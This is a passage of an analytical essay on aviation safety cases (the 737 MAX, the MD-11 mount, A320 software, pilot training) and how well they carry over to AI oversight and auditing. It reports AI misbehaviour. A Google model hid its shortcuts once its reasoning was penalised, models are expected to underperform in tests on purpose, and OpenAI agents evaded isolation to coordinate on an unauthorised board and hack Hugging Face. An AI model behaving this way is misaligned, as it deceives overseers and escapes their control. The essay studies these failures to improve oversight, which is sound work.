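The Act also set up an expert panel to examine safety culture at manufacturers with ODAs. It reported on Boeing in February 2024 and found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety. Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit to make it harder to interfere with designees, but the panel thought that managers could still retaliate, for example through decisions about pay.

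In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9, and the FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month (Aero Corner, *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*). The FAA had issued every new MAX's airworthiness certificate itself since 2019, including the one for this aircraft, which was only a few months old, so delegation of the final check was not to blame. An inspector at the end of the production line is unlikely to notice missing bolts behind a finished cabin wall.

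### Who signs for each new aircraft

The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. It began to return the authority for both aircraft on 29 September 2025, when it and Boeing started issuing certificates in alternate weeks. According to the FAA (2025), this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, where they would be more likely to see a mistake like the missing bolts.

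Over the next eight months, the FAA found comparable production quality whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. It restored Boeing's full authority on 20 July 2026. The comparison was sensible because the two groups alternated weeks, so they checked similar aircraft from the same factories. Boeing's designees were about as strict as the FAA's inspectors while both knew the FAA was comparing them. The comparison could not reveal how many defects both groups missed, or whether the designees will stay as strict now that it has ended and Boeing wants to build more aircraft.

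The July decision covers only the certificates for individual aircraft, not the approval of designs. A MAX with the original MCAS would have qualified for such a certificate, because the flaw was in the approved design. Boeing's designees can still do some of the work of certifying a design, but the FAA grants the type certificate.

The FAA certified the smallest version of the MAX, the MAX 7, on 3 August 2026. It first required Boeing to update the flight-control software, improve the cockpit alerts and redesign the engine anti-ice system, which could overheat, according to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026). Boeing (2026) describes the approval as an amended type certificate, so the MAX 7, like earlier MAX versions, is legally a modification of the 737 that the FAA first certified in 1967.

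## Other failures that spread through shared designs, parts and training

Other airliners besides the 737 MAX have had a dangerous flaw in every copy. Airlines have also shared faulty parts and software, and taught thousands of pilots the same faulty techniques. In the table, the first warning is the earliest known event that could have revealed the problem. The binding fix is the first compulsory order that corrected the hazard or grounded the aircraft. Most of the crashes had other causes too, so the last column counts deaths in accidents where the shared flaw may have contributed.

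| What was shared | First warning | Time to a binding fix | Exposed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet cabin structure | Crash near Elba, January 1954 | 3 months (grounding) | Fewer than 20 aircraft | 56 |
| DC-10 cargo door | Door lost over Ontario, June 1972 | 21 months | Every DC-10 in service | 346 |
| 737 rudder valve | Crash at Colorado Springs, March 1991 | About 6 years | More than 2,000 aircraft | 157 |
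| 787 battery | Fire at Boston, January 2013 | 9 days (grounding) | 50 aircraft | 0 |
| MD-11 engine mount | Broken bearing, 2002 | 23 years (grounding) | 167 US aircraft, including related models | 15 |
| A330 and A340 airspeed probes | Lost airspeed readings, May 2008 | 15 months | About 200 aircraft | 228 |
| A320-family flight-control computer | JetBlue flight pitched down, October 2025 | 29 days | Up to about 6,000 aircraft | 0 |
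| Rudder training at American Airlines | Letter from manufacturers, August 1997 | 15 years (change to the aircraft) | The airline's pilots | 265 |
| Stall-recovery training | Colgan Air crash, February 2009 | Nearly 5 years (US rule) | Airline pilots worldwide | 50 |

### Flaws in a shared design

On 10 January 1954 a Comet, the first model of jet airliner, broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. The British airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets, and engineers modified them to guard against every cause they could think of, but did not realise that repeated pressurisation was cracking the cabin. Flights resumed after ten weeks, before anyone knew what had caused the crash, and on 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. Britain then withdrew the Comet's certificate. Government engineers put a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside until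 the fuselage burst, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights.

The Boeing 787 flew again in 2013 although investigators had not established for certain why its batteries short-circuited. One battery caught fire in Boston on 7 January, and another overheated over Japan nine days later. The FAA grounded the aircraft that day. Boeing had predicted smoke from a battery less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000. At the predicted rate, the chance of two such events in that time was about 1 in 20,000. After the grounding, Boeing put each battery in a steel box that vented smoke outside and would contain a fire whatever its cause.

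The DC-10's rear cargo door caused a fatal crash after investigators had already diagnosed the problem. In June 1972 the door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open over Ontario. The loss of pressure below the cabin collapsed part of the floor, which damaged the control cables running through it, but the crew landed safely. The NTSB recommended changing the door and adding vents to the floor. The FAA's administrator accepted the manufacturer's promise to improve the door through service bulletins, which airlines did not have to follow. In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died. Factory records listed modifications to its door that workers had not completed.

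The fault in the 737's rudder took much longer to diagnose. After the 1991 crash at Colorado Springs, which killed 25 people, the NTSB could not determine the cause. A similar crash near Pittsburgh in 1994 killed 132. Neither aircraft's flight recorder registered the rudder's position. In 1996 another 737 rolled unexpectedly but landed, which gave investigators an intact aircraft and pilots they could interview. The NTSB concluded in 1999 that a jam in the rudder's control valve could make the rudder move opposite to the pilot's command. The FAA had ordered a redesigned valve in 1997, and in 2002 it gave airlines six years to install a new control system.

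### The MD-11 engine mount

On 4 November 2025 an engine tore off a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft never rose above 29 feet and crashed within seconds, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground.

The engine hung from a pylon. Two metal lugs, which held a single spherical bearing, attached the pylon's rear end to the wing. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reports that fatigue cracks had formed all the way around a groove inside the bearing's outer ring, which had split in two. According to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), Boeing knew that these rings could crack but had calculated that if one lug failed, the other would hold the engine. However, a broken ring could damage both lugs, and both gave way. The second lug was a poor backup because it depended on the same bearing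 as the first.

Boeing first heard of a broken ring in 2002, in a case where the ring had also bent a lug. In September 2007 a maintenance company found a broken ring and a cracked lug on an aircraft that had made only 6,058 flights. Boeing told the FAA that the problem was "not a safety issue". An FAA adviser testified in May 2026 that the cracked lug had not come up in the agency's safety process, and that the decision might well have been different if it had.

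Boeing designed a new bearing without the groove and recommended it to airlines in 2008. It made the recommendation in a service letter, normally used for routine information, and did not mention the cracked lug. In a second letter in 2011, Boeing described four broken rings but said such failures would not endanger a flight. Airlines could still replace a worn bearing with one of the old design. UPS reviewed both letters and decided to take no action.

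Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*, reports that Boeing also added a better inspection to its maintenance manual. According to UPS, Boeing never put it in the federally approved schedule, which would have made the inspection compulsory.

The NTSB found ten earlier bearing failures. Boeing had received reports of seven and the FAA of four, but only two had gone to both and one to neither. Ten failures without a crash are too few to prove much, though they may have seemed to support Boeing's analysis. If each failure had a one-in-four chance of causing a crash, all ten would still end safely about 6 percent of the time.

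In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to postpone the first detailed inspection of the lugs and other structural parts from 19,900 flights to 29,260. The FAA approved the change after a review that, according to Aviation Week, relied heavily on Boeing's analysis. The aircraft that crashed had made 21,043 flights, so it would have been due for inspection before the crash under the old limit. Even the old limit was too late for some aircraft, because the lug found in 2007 had cracked after less than a third as many flights.

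Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA investigator, told Funk that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company had all contributed to the accident. UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company relied on Boeing's judgement that a broken bearing was harmless, so the four organisations did not provide independent checks.

The FAA grounded the MD-11 four days after the crash. Six days later it extended the order to the DC-10 and MD-10, which have similar pylons, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025). UPS found broken rings on three of its 26 MD-11s and retired them all. FedEx's MD-11s began flying again on 10 May 2026, as Air Data News' *FedEx resumes MD-11 cargo operations after FAA approval* reports. Airlines must now replace the bearings every 4,000 flights. In July the NTSB still seemed unlikely to publish its final report before late 2026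 or early 2027, so its conclusions about the cause could go beyond the evidence from its hearing.

*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains why such accidents can repeat. Its example is an Aloha Airlines 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage in April 1988, killing a flight attendant. Engineers knew that the skin of some early 737s could crack. They expected inspectors to notice in time, and they had divided the skin into small panels so that a tear would open one panel and release the pressure safely, but both protections failed.

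Downer calls this an "epistemic accident". Like his "rational" accidents, it came from a reasonable but mistaken belief. He contrasts it with sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which many trivial faults combine by chance. The same coincidence is unlikely to happen twice, but a mistaken belief built into a design can cause the same accident again until someone corrects it. The MD-11 fits this description only partly, because by 2007 Boeing had evidence that should have made it reconsider its mistaken belief.

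### Parts and software

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris ran into ice crystals over the Atlantic. The ice blocked all three of its airspeed probes, which were the same model. The autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. All 228 people aboard died. The false readings lasted only about a minute, so the blocked probes started the emergency but do not fully explain the crash.

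Air France had been losing airspeed readings on its A330s and A340s since May 2008, and had started to replace the probes days before the accident. At the end of August 2009, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made replacement compulsory and required at least two of the three probes to come from a different manufacturer. This made all three less likely to fail from the same weakness, although severe icing can affect any probe.

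The recall of Airbus A320-family aircraft in November 2025 followed a much milder event. On 30 October a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark when its nose suddenly dropped. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people aboard suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of the agency's records. The dive lasted four to five seconds, according to the French accident investigator's preliminary notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. It probably occurred as control switched between two of the computers that move the elevators and the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll. If so, the aircraft was vulnerable while it was using its redundancy.

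Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data used by the flight controls, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. The affected computers ran a particular software version. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the elevators move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. On 28 November EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight, and the FAA issued a matching order the same day.

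Most aircraft needed only an earlier version of the software, which a technician could load through a cable. RTHK (2025), a Hong Kong broadcaster, reported that Airbus first estimated three hours per aircraft, while American Airlines expected about two. Early reports suggested that about 1,000 older jets would need new hardware, which would take longer. Airbus (2025) announced that by 1 December fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the modification.

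Well under 6,000 aircraft may have needed work. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 US aircraft covered by its order might need modification, at a labour cost of $255 each. Daily Sabah's *Majority of recalled A320 jets received required update* reports that Airbus lacked up-to-date information about which software each aircraft was using. Airbus's first alert did not list the affected aircraft, so airlines had to work out which ones to repair.

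Reverting to the old software was quick partly because engineers already had a version they trusted. If the flaw had been in every version since the first A320, they would have had to write and test a correction while thousands of aircraft waited.

### Training that taught the wrong response

A flawed technique can spread between aircraft that share no parts, because pilots keep their habits when they change aircraft. On 12 November 2001 an American Airlines Airbus A300 flew through another aircraft's wake after leaving New York. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard in alternating directions until the tail fin broke off. The crash killed 260 people aboard and five on the ground.

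The NTSB concluded in 2004 that the first officer's rudder movements were unnecessary and excessive. It listed the sensitivity of the A300's rudder controls and American's training in how to recover from an upset as contributing factors. A simulator exercise had exaggerated the effect of an aircraft's wake and made strong use of the rudder seem necessary. Airbus, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and the FAA had warned American in writing in August 1997 that its course emphasized the rudder too much. But the training explains only part of what happened, because thousands of pilots took the course without breaking an aircraft, and a colleague remembered this first officer using the rudder aggressively years earlier. The FAA did not require changes to the A300's controls, or a warning against such rudder movements, until 2012.

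Much of the industry shared a flaw in how it trained pilots for stalls. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall, but examiners had long marked pilots partly on how little height they lost, which encouraged pilots to add power and keep the nose up. In February 2009 the captain of a Colgan Air turboprop pulled back on the controls when the stall warning came on near Buffalo, New York, and 50 people died. Four months later, the Air France pilots also kept the nose up for most of their stall.

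Aircraft manufacturers then agreed on a new procedure that made lowering the nose the first step, and regulators around the world adopted it. In 2013 the FAA required pilots to practice full stalls, with a deadline of 2019. Nobody can be sure the old training caused either crash, since surprised and confused pilots may pull back on the controls regardless of their training. Even so, the old tests rewarded pilots for something that could make a stall worse.

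### What limited the spread

In six of the nine cases, the first warning involved no deaths. For two of these six, the 787 and the A320, the authorities issued a binding order within a month, and no one died. In the other four, they took at least 15 months, and 854 people died in related accidents before the orders came. The comparison favours speed partly because a long delay that ended harmlessly would be unlikely to attract attention and be chosen as a case.

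The ease of the repair also matters, because a regulator can more readily demand a simple precaution while the evidence is still uncertain. Reloading the A320's software took a few hours, while a thorough inspection of the MD-11's bearings meant removing the engines.

Some failures are also easier to notice than others. People noticed smoke from a 787 battery immediately, but a broken MD-11 bearing was hidden inside the engine mount. Flight recorders make hidden failures easier to find, and McCormick and colleagues note that their capacity has grown to give investigators the data they need. The Air France recorders spent almost two years on the seabed before a search team recovered them. Investigators could then establish what the pilots had done and what had happened to the probes.

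McCormick and colleagues also credit the industry's openness. Manufacturers and airlines help investigators and accept the publication of data they might prefer to keep private, because another accident of the same kind would damage public confidence in all of them. The NTSB's public hearing on the MD-11 brought together incidents that no single organisation had fully recorded. But this happened only after the crash, and until then the company responsible for the design was the main judge of whether the bearings were dangerous.

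An airworthiness directive can require every airline to act on a known hazard. The DC-10 and MD-11 show what can happen when a manufacturer relies on recommendations instead. But regulators can't turn every report into an order. Boeing alone sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year, according to Aviation Week. About half describe potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 lead to directives.

Grounding is the quickest way to stop a flaw from causing another crash, but it causes more disruption when airlines depend heavily on one design. The A320 family had about 11,300 aircraft in operation. The recall affected more than 70 percent of the fleet of Avianca, a Colombian airline, which stopped selling tickets for travel until 8 December. If the repair had taken months, regulators would have been under great pressure to let the aircraft keep flying. Buying several types of aircraft therefore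 gives an airline some protection, even if no type is safer than the others.

Flawed training takes longer to fix. A regulator can ban a bad technique immediately, but airlines still have to retrain their pilots, and a pilot under stress may revert to the old habit.

### What the cases leave out

These nine cases are famous because something went badly wrong or a recall disrupted travel around the world, so they cannot show how often shared designs fail. Measuring that would require counting all the shared designs, parts and courses in use, including those that never caused trouble. At Boeing's current rate, its reports alone would lead to 500 to 1,000 airworthiness directives in a decade, most of which would never become well known.

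Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. According to Downer, the sociologist Barry Turner found ignored warnings before every disaster he studied. But someone reading thousands of reports a year does not know which one will matter. A fair test would compare the MD-11 reports with others that looked equally serious at the time but were not followed by an accident.

The cases also cannot show how many accidents sharing has prevented. Inspectors found broken bearings on three UPS aircraft because a fourth of the same design had crashed. Any of the three might have crashed, or all might have flown safely until retirement.

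## How far AI safety practice meets the conditions that worked in aviation

Whether AI developers should copy the airlines depends on why flying became safe, and on whether the same reasons apply to AI.

### Arguments over the aviation model

In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, the aviation professor James Higgins gives shared data much of the credit for airline safety. For most of the twentieth century, the industry learned from crashes. After 1997, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team also looked for trouble in the records of ordinary flights and in reports that staff could submit anonymously and without punishment. Analysts might notice, for example, that aircraft were approaching a runway too fast before one crashed there. The team also decided that airlines would not compete on safety.

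Higgins thinks AI companies still work on safety separately and mostly react to mistakes. He proposes a similar team of developers, regulators and academics. Every AI product would have a button that let users report unsafe answers to this team as well as the company.

The risk of flying had been falling for decades before the Commercial Aviation Safety Team existed, so the team can't take most of the credit for safer flying. But pooled data did help airlines find the cause of repeated false terrain warnings, and AI developers could also pool data to look for shared weaknesses.

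Competition might stop companies from cooperating on safety. *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) describes a study in which Will Hunt interviewed people in aviation about whether competition was eroding safety as the industry adopted AI. Hunt found little sign that it was. Companies used AI for tasks such as route planning and predicting maintenance, but held back from giving it full control of a flight. They also discouraged each other from advertising on safety, since doubts about one aircraft can put passengers off flying altogether. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it.

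Hunt studied companies that already faced strict certification, so his findings can't show how AI developers behave without it. Secrecy is also a bigger problem in AI. An airline can warn its rivals about a confusing runway without giving up a commercial advantage, but evidence about how dangerous an AI model is may help a rival build a stronger one.

Sceptics also argue that if a company imports expensive practices unsuited to its work, it may follow them only on paper while its staff get used to ignoring them. Even in aviation, where the practices fit, Berman recorded about 15 departures from procedure per flight. Sceptics further object that checklists suit repetitive work, and much AI research is not repetitive. Some tasks are, however, such as checking a model's permissions before giving it access to the internet.

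The other objection is that aviation's success is specific to its machines. If Downer is right that airliners are reliable because they change slowly and fly a great deal, AI developers could copy all of aviation's committees and forms without getting the same result.

### Many similar trials and stable designs

AI developers can collect trials much faster than airlines because they can run many copies of a model at once. Showing that a model takes some disastrous action less than once in a billion tasks would require about three billion tasks without that action, just as showing the same rate per flight hour would require about three billion flight hours. At a hypothetical rate of 100 million tasks a day, a developer could finish in a month instead of centuries.

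But the tasks must resemble the situations that matter. Three billion answers to ordinary questions show little about whether a model would sabotage the software that monitors it, because answering them gave it little opportunity to do so. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also expect more capable systems to be more likely to perform poorly in tests on purpose, whereas an aircraft does not fly differently because an inspector is watching.

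AI models also change too quickly to build up a long record. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and report that some developers have updated a model while evaluators were still testing it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

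Some experience with one model presumably carries over to the next, but AI developers lack the decades of records that help aircraft engineers judge which changes are small. AI is further from meeting this condition than any of the others that helped aviation.

### Failures that people can see

An airliner crash is obvious, but an AI model can do something wrong without leaving a clear trace. Developers often look for such behaviour in the reasoning a model writes out while working through a task.

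*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that shows how this can mislead. Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

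Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google must have had another way to detect shortcuts, because it counted ones the reasoning didn't mention. Similarly, if an airline punished pilots for reporting their mistakes, reports would fall even if flying got no safer. Google gives the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

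### Survivable failures and independent investigators

Investigators can learn from a plane crash because the rest of the industry survives it. The AI failures investigated so far were survivable too. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to keep the roughly 700 agents isolated from each other. The agents found a way to communicate and together did things that none could have done alone.

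Nobody could use the lessons of a failure that people couldn't correct. Shared practices might still make the first such failure less likely, as in the example of ten attempts, but developers would have to base them on smaller incidents. The Hugging Face hack is probably more useful for this than a million wrong answers to ordinary questions, because an AI system that permanently escaped human control might also start by getting around its restrictions.

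Three outsiders spent six days at OpenAI investigating the hack. Two were METR staff members and one was a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), found that the agents had coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board.

OpenAI also published its own technical report. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that it mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. He found the outside investigation far more revealing. That is one reader's opinion, but it fits aviation's experience that a company is not the best judge of its own accident.

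Three people with six days are a poor substitute for a permanent agency such as the NTSB. The US government has an AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, raising concerns about the centre's independence. The NTSB would find it harder to criticise the FAA if its investigators reported to the FAA's administrator.

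### The power to stop a fleet

AI developers can respond to a fault faster than aircraft manufacturers when they run the model on their own computers, because they can switch off every copy within minutes. Airlines took about three days to modify nearly all the affected Airbus A320s, which was fast for aviation.

They lose this advantage once other people have copies of the model. Aircraft owners can't secretly copy an airliner, so an airworthiness directive reaches every aircraft of a type. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Large providers already have commercial technology for 15 of them, but none would be adequate against a technically advanced state that was running the model itself. People who download a model can also retrain it to remove its built-in safeguards.

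Someone also needs the legal authority to order a stop. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since the 2nd of that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are the closest parallel to an airworthiness directive, though a ban in Europe would not stop a company from using a model elsewhere. Ansari adds that the EU's rules cover models a company uses only internally, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out how to apply them in practice.

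### Who should check AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which outside experts use confidential information to verify a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against agreed standards. They cite the 737 MAX to argue that letting a company certify its own product creates a dangerous conflict of interest, and that regulators without enough technical knowledge become "rubber stamps".

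The paper also argues that governments can't match private salaries, so private auditors should do most of the work under public supervision. The MAX case supports this conclusion less clearly. Boeing's designees were private employees with plenty of expertise, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought delegation could be safe with adequate oversight. The case supports giving regulators more engineers at least as strongly. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, so they may gain from a larger market for audits.

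The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at the organisation. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

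AI evaluation is still small and rushed compared with aircraft certification. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time at specialised organisations evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. Boeing's certification unit alone had about 1,500 people. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks with a model, and sometimes only days, while certifying an aircraft takes months or longer. Most evaluators could only send the model questions and read its answers.

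Demand for auditors is about to grow, because six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December under a White House accord signed in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They must have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The standards concern controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

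The accord is voluntary, and Stan notes that it sets no date for the auditors to finish. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring signatories to have independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is also voluntary, but regulators presume that signatories comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

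### Independent verification organisations and insurance

Several American proposals would make private checks part of the law. The government would set safety goals and license independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would compete to certify developers against those goals. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules would soon become outdated. Private verifiers could update their technical standards faster.

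AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how far these plans have got. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs. Their certification would give a developer an advantage in court, but not complete protection from liability. A similar bill in California failed.

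The essay's main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, giving the verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. The small number of customers makes this worse. If five IVOs competed for six large developers, losing one client could cost an IVO most of its income. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting it.

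An IVO would still be more independent than Boeing's designees, whose managers also worked for Boeing. Brundage and colleagues suggest further protections, such as standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before staff can move between auditors and developers. A regulator could also assign an IVO to each developer and collect the fee itself.

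AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer would have a reason to be strict, because it would lose its own money on claims if it underestimated a developer's risks.

Insurance works best for harms that an insurer can afford to cover. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would cost society $1 trillion, but the insurer has only $10 billion. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year. The insurer can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is $10 million a year, a hundredth of society's. If several developers shared a flaw, they might also all make claims at once. Insurers are reluctant to cover AI even without a requirement to include such disasters, and Brundage and colleagues report that some exclude harm from AI altogether.

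### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic gives an idea of how much a well-informed outsider can add. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October 2026, studying internal data and holding about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

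METR estimated that the rate of progress had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Outsiders could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that, apart from one jump, the models Anthropic had released were consistent with a steady rate of progress. The acceleration became clear only when METR added models that Anthropic was using internally.

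Access also showed that Anthropic had sounded more certain in public than in private. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

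The public statement and Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to an existing system were both accurate, but each could leave a reader less worried than the full facts would. Unlike Boeing, Anthropic gave its outside reviewer the fuller account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

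In May, METR (2026) had also found that the company's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it cited had a small sample and imprecise questions.

The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any confidential information, and METR had the right to say when Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable if faster progress is itself dangerous. But METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers must trust its judgement on points where other experts might disagree.

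Aviation investigators can challenge each other more easily than AI evaluators can. The NTSB knew the evidence on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, so it could object that Ethiopia's report had left out signs of a bird strike. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving complete audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A second evaluator with the same access could also check the first one's interpretation without revealing anything to competitors.

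### What AI developers share

A shared safety practice is less dangerous if each company can examine and change it. The table shows whether companies can do this for six things that AI developers share or could share.

| What they share | Would a hidden flaw reach every developer? | How could someone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Unlikely, because each developer can check a report against its own systems | Another developer cannot reproduce the problem |
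| Written procedures | Only those that adopt the procedure without adapting it | Staff find a step that makes no sense, or an incident happens despite it |
| Training methods | Yes, if all use the same method | Someone compares models trained in different ways |
| Base models | Every product built on the model, but not developers that train their own | Unrelated products fail on the same input |
| Test suites | Every developer that relies on them | Models that passed fail in use, or in a different test |
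| Auditors | Every client of the same auditor | A second auditor uses different methods |

The Google training run shows why the first and third rows differ. If other developers had copied the mistaken penalty, each would have seen fewer openly discussed shortcuts, and their matching results would have looked like confirmation that the penalty worked. By publishing what went wrong, Google gave them a warning they could test. If the warning was wrong for another company's models, that company would lose some time and perhaps a useful training technique.

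Brundage and colleagues favour auditing the most advanced models because a safety improvement in a base model helps every product built on it. A flaw in the base model would reach the same products. The leading developers mostly train their own models, but this gives only partial protection against shared flaws, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Shared tests can fail without anyone noticing. If a test's questions end up in a model's training data, the model may score well because it has seen the answers. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise that they won't train on evaluators' questions. When every developer uses the same public test, all their scores can rise at once for this reason. A test that its makers keep secret and replace regularly would be harder to spoil, but outsiders would find it harder to spot its mistakes.

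Auditors are the hardest case, because working with many companies is also what makes them useful. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and has tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents. It can recognise a problem at one company that it first saw at another. But if its methods miss some kind of danger, they may miss it at all five. The accord's deadline could add to this risk by sending six companies to the same small group of auditors in the same month.

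Hiring two auditors helps only if they work differently. In an invented example, one auditor finds eight flaws in a model and another finds six, including four that the first also found. If they searched independently, this overlap suggests that the first auditor finds about two-thirds of the model's flaws. The model would then have about 12 flaws (8 × 6 ÷ 4), of which the auditors have found ten.

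Now suppose that the auditors use the same methods and that all six of the second auditor's flaws are also on the first one's list. The same calculation gives a total of eight flaws, so their search would look complete even if the model had 12 and four remained unfound. A regulator could test for this by planting flaws in a model, giving it to both auditors, and counting how many of those flaws they both missed.
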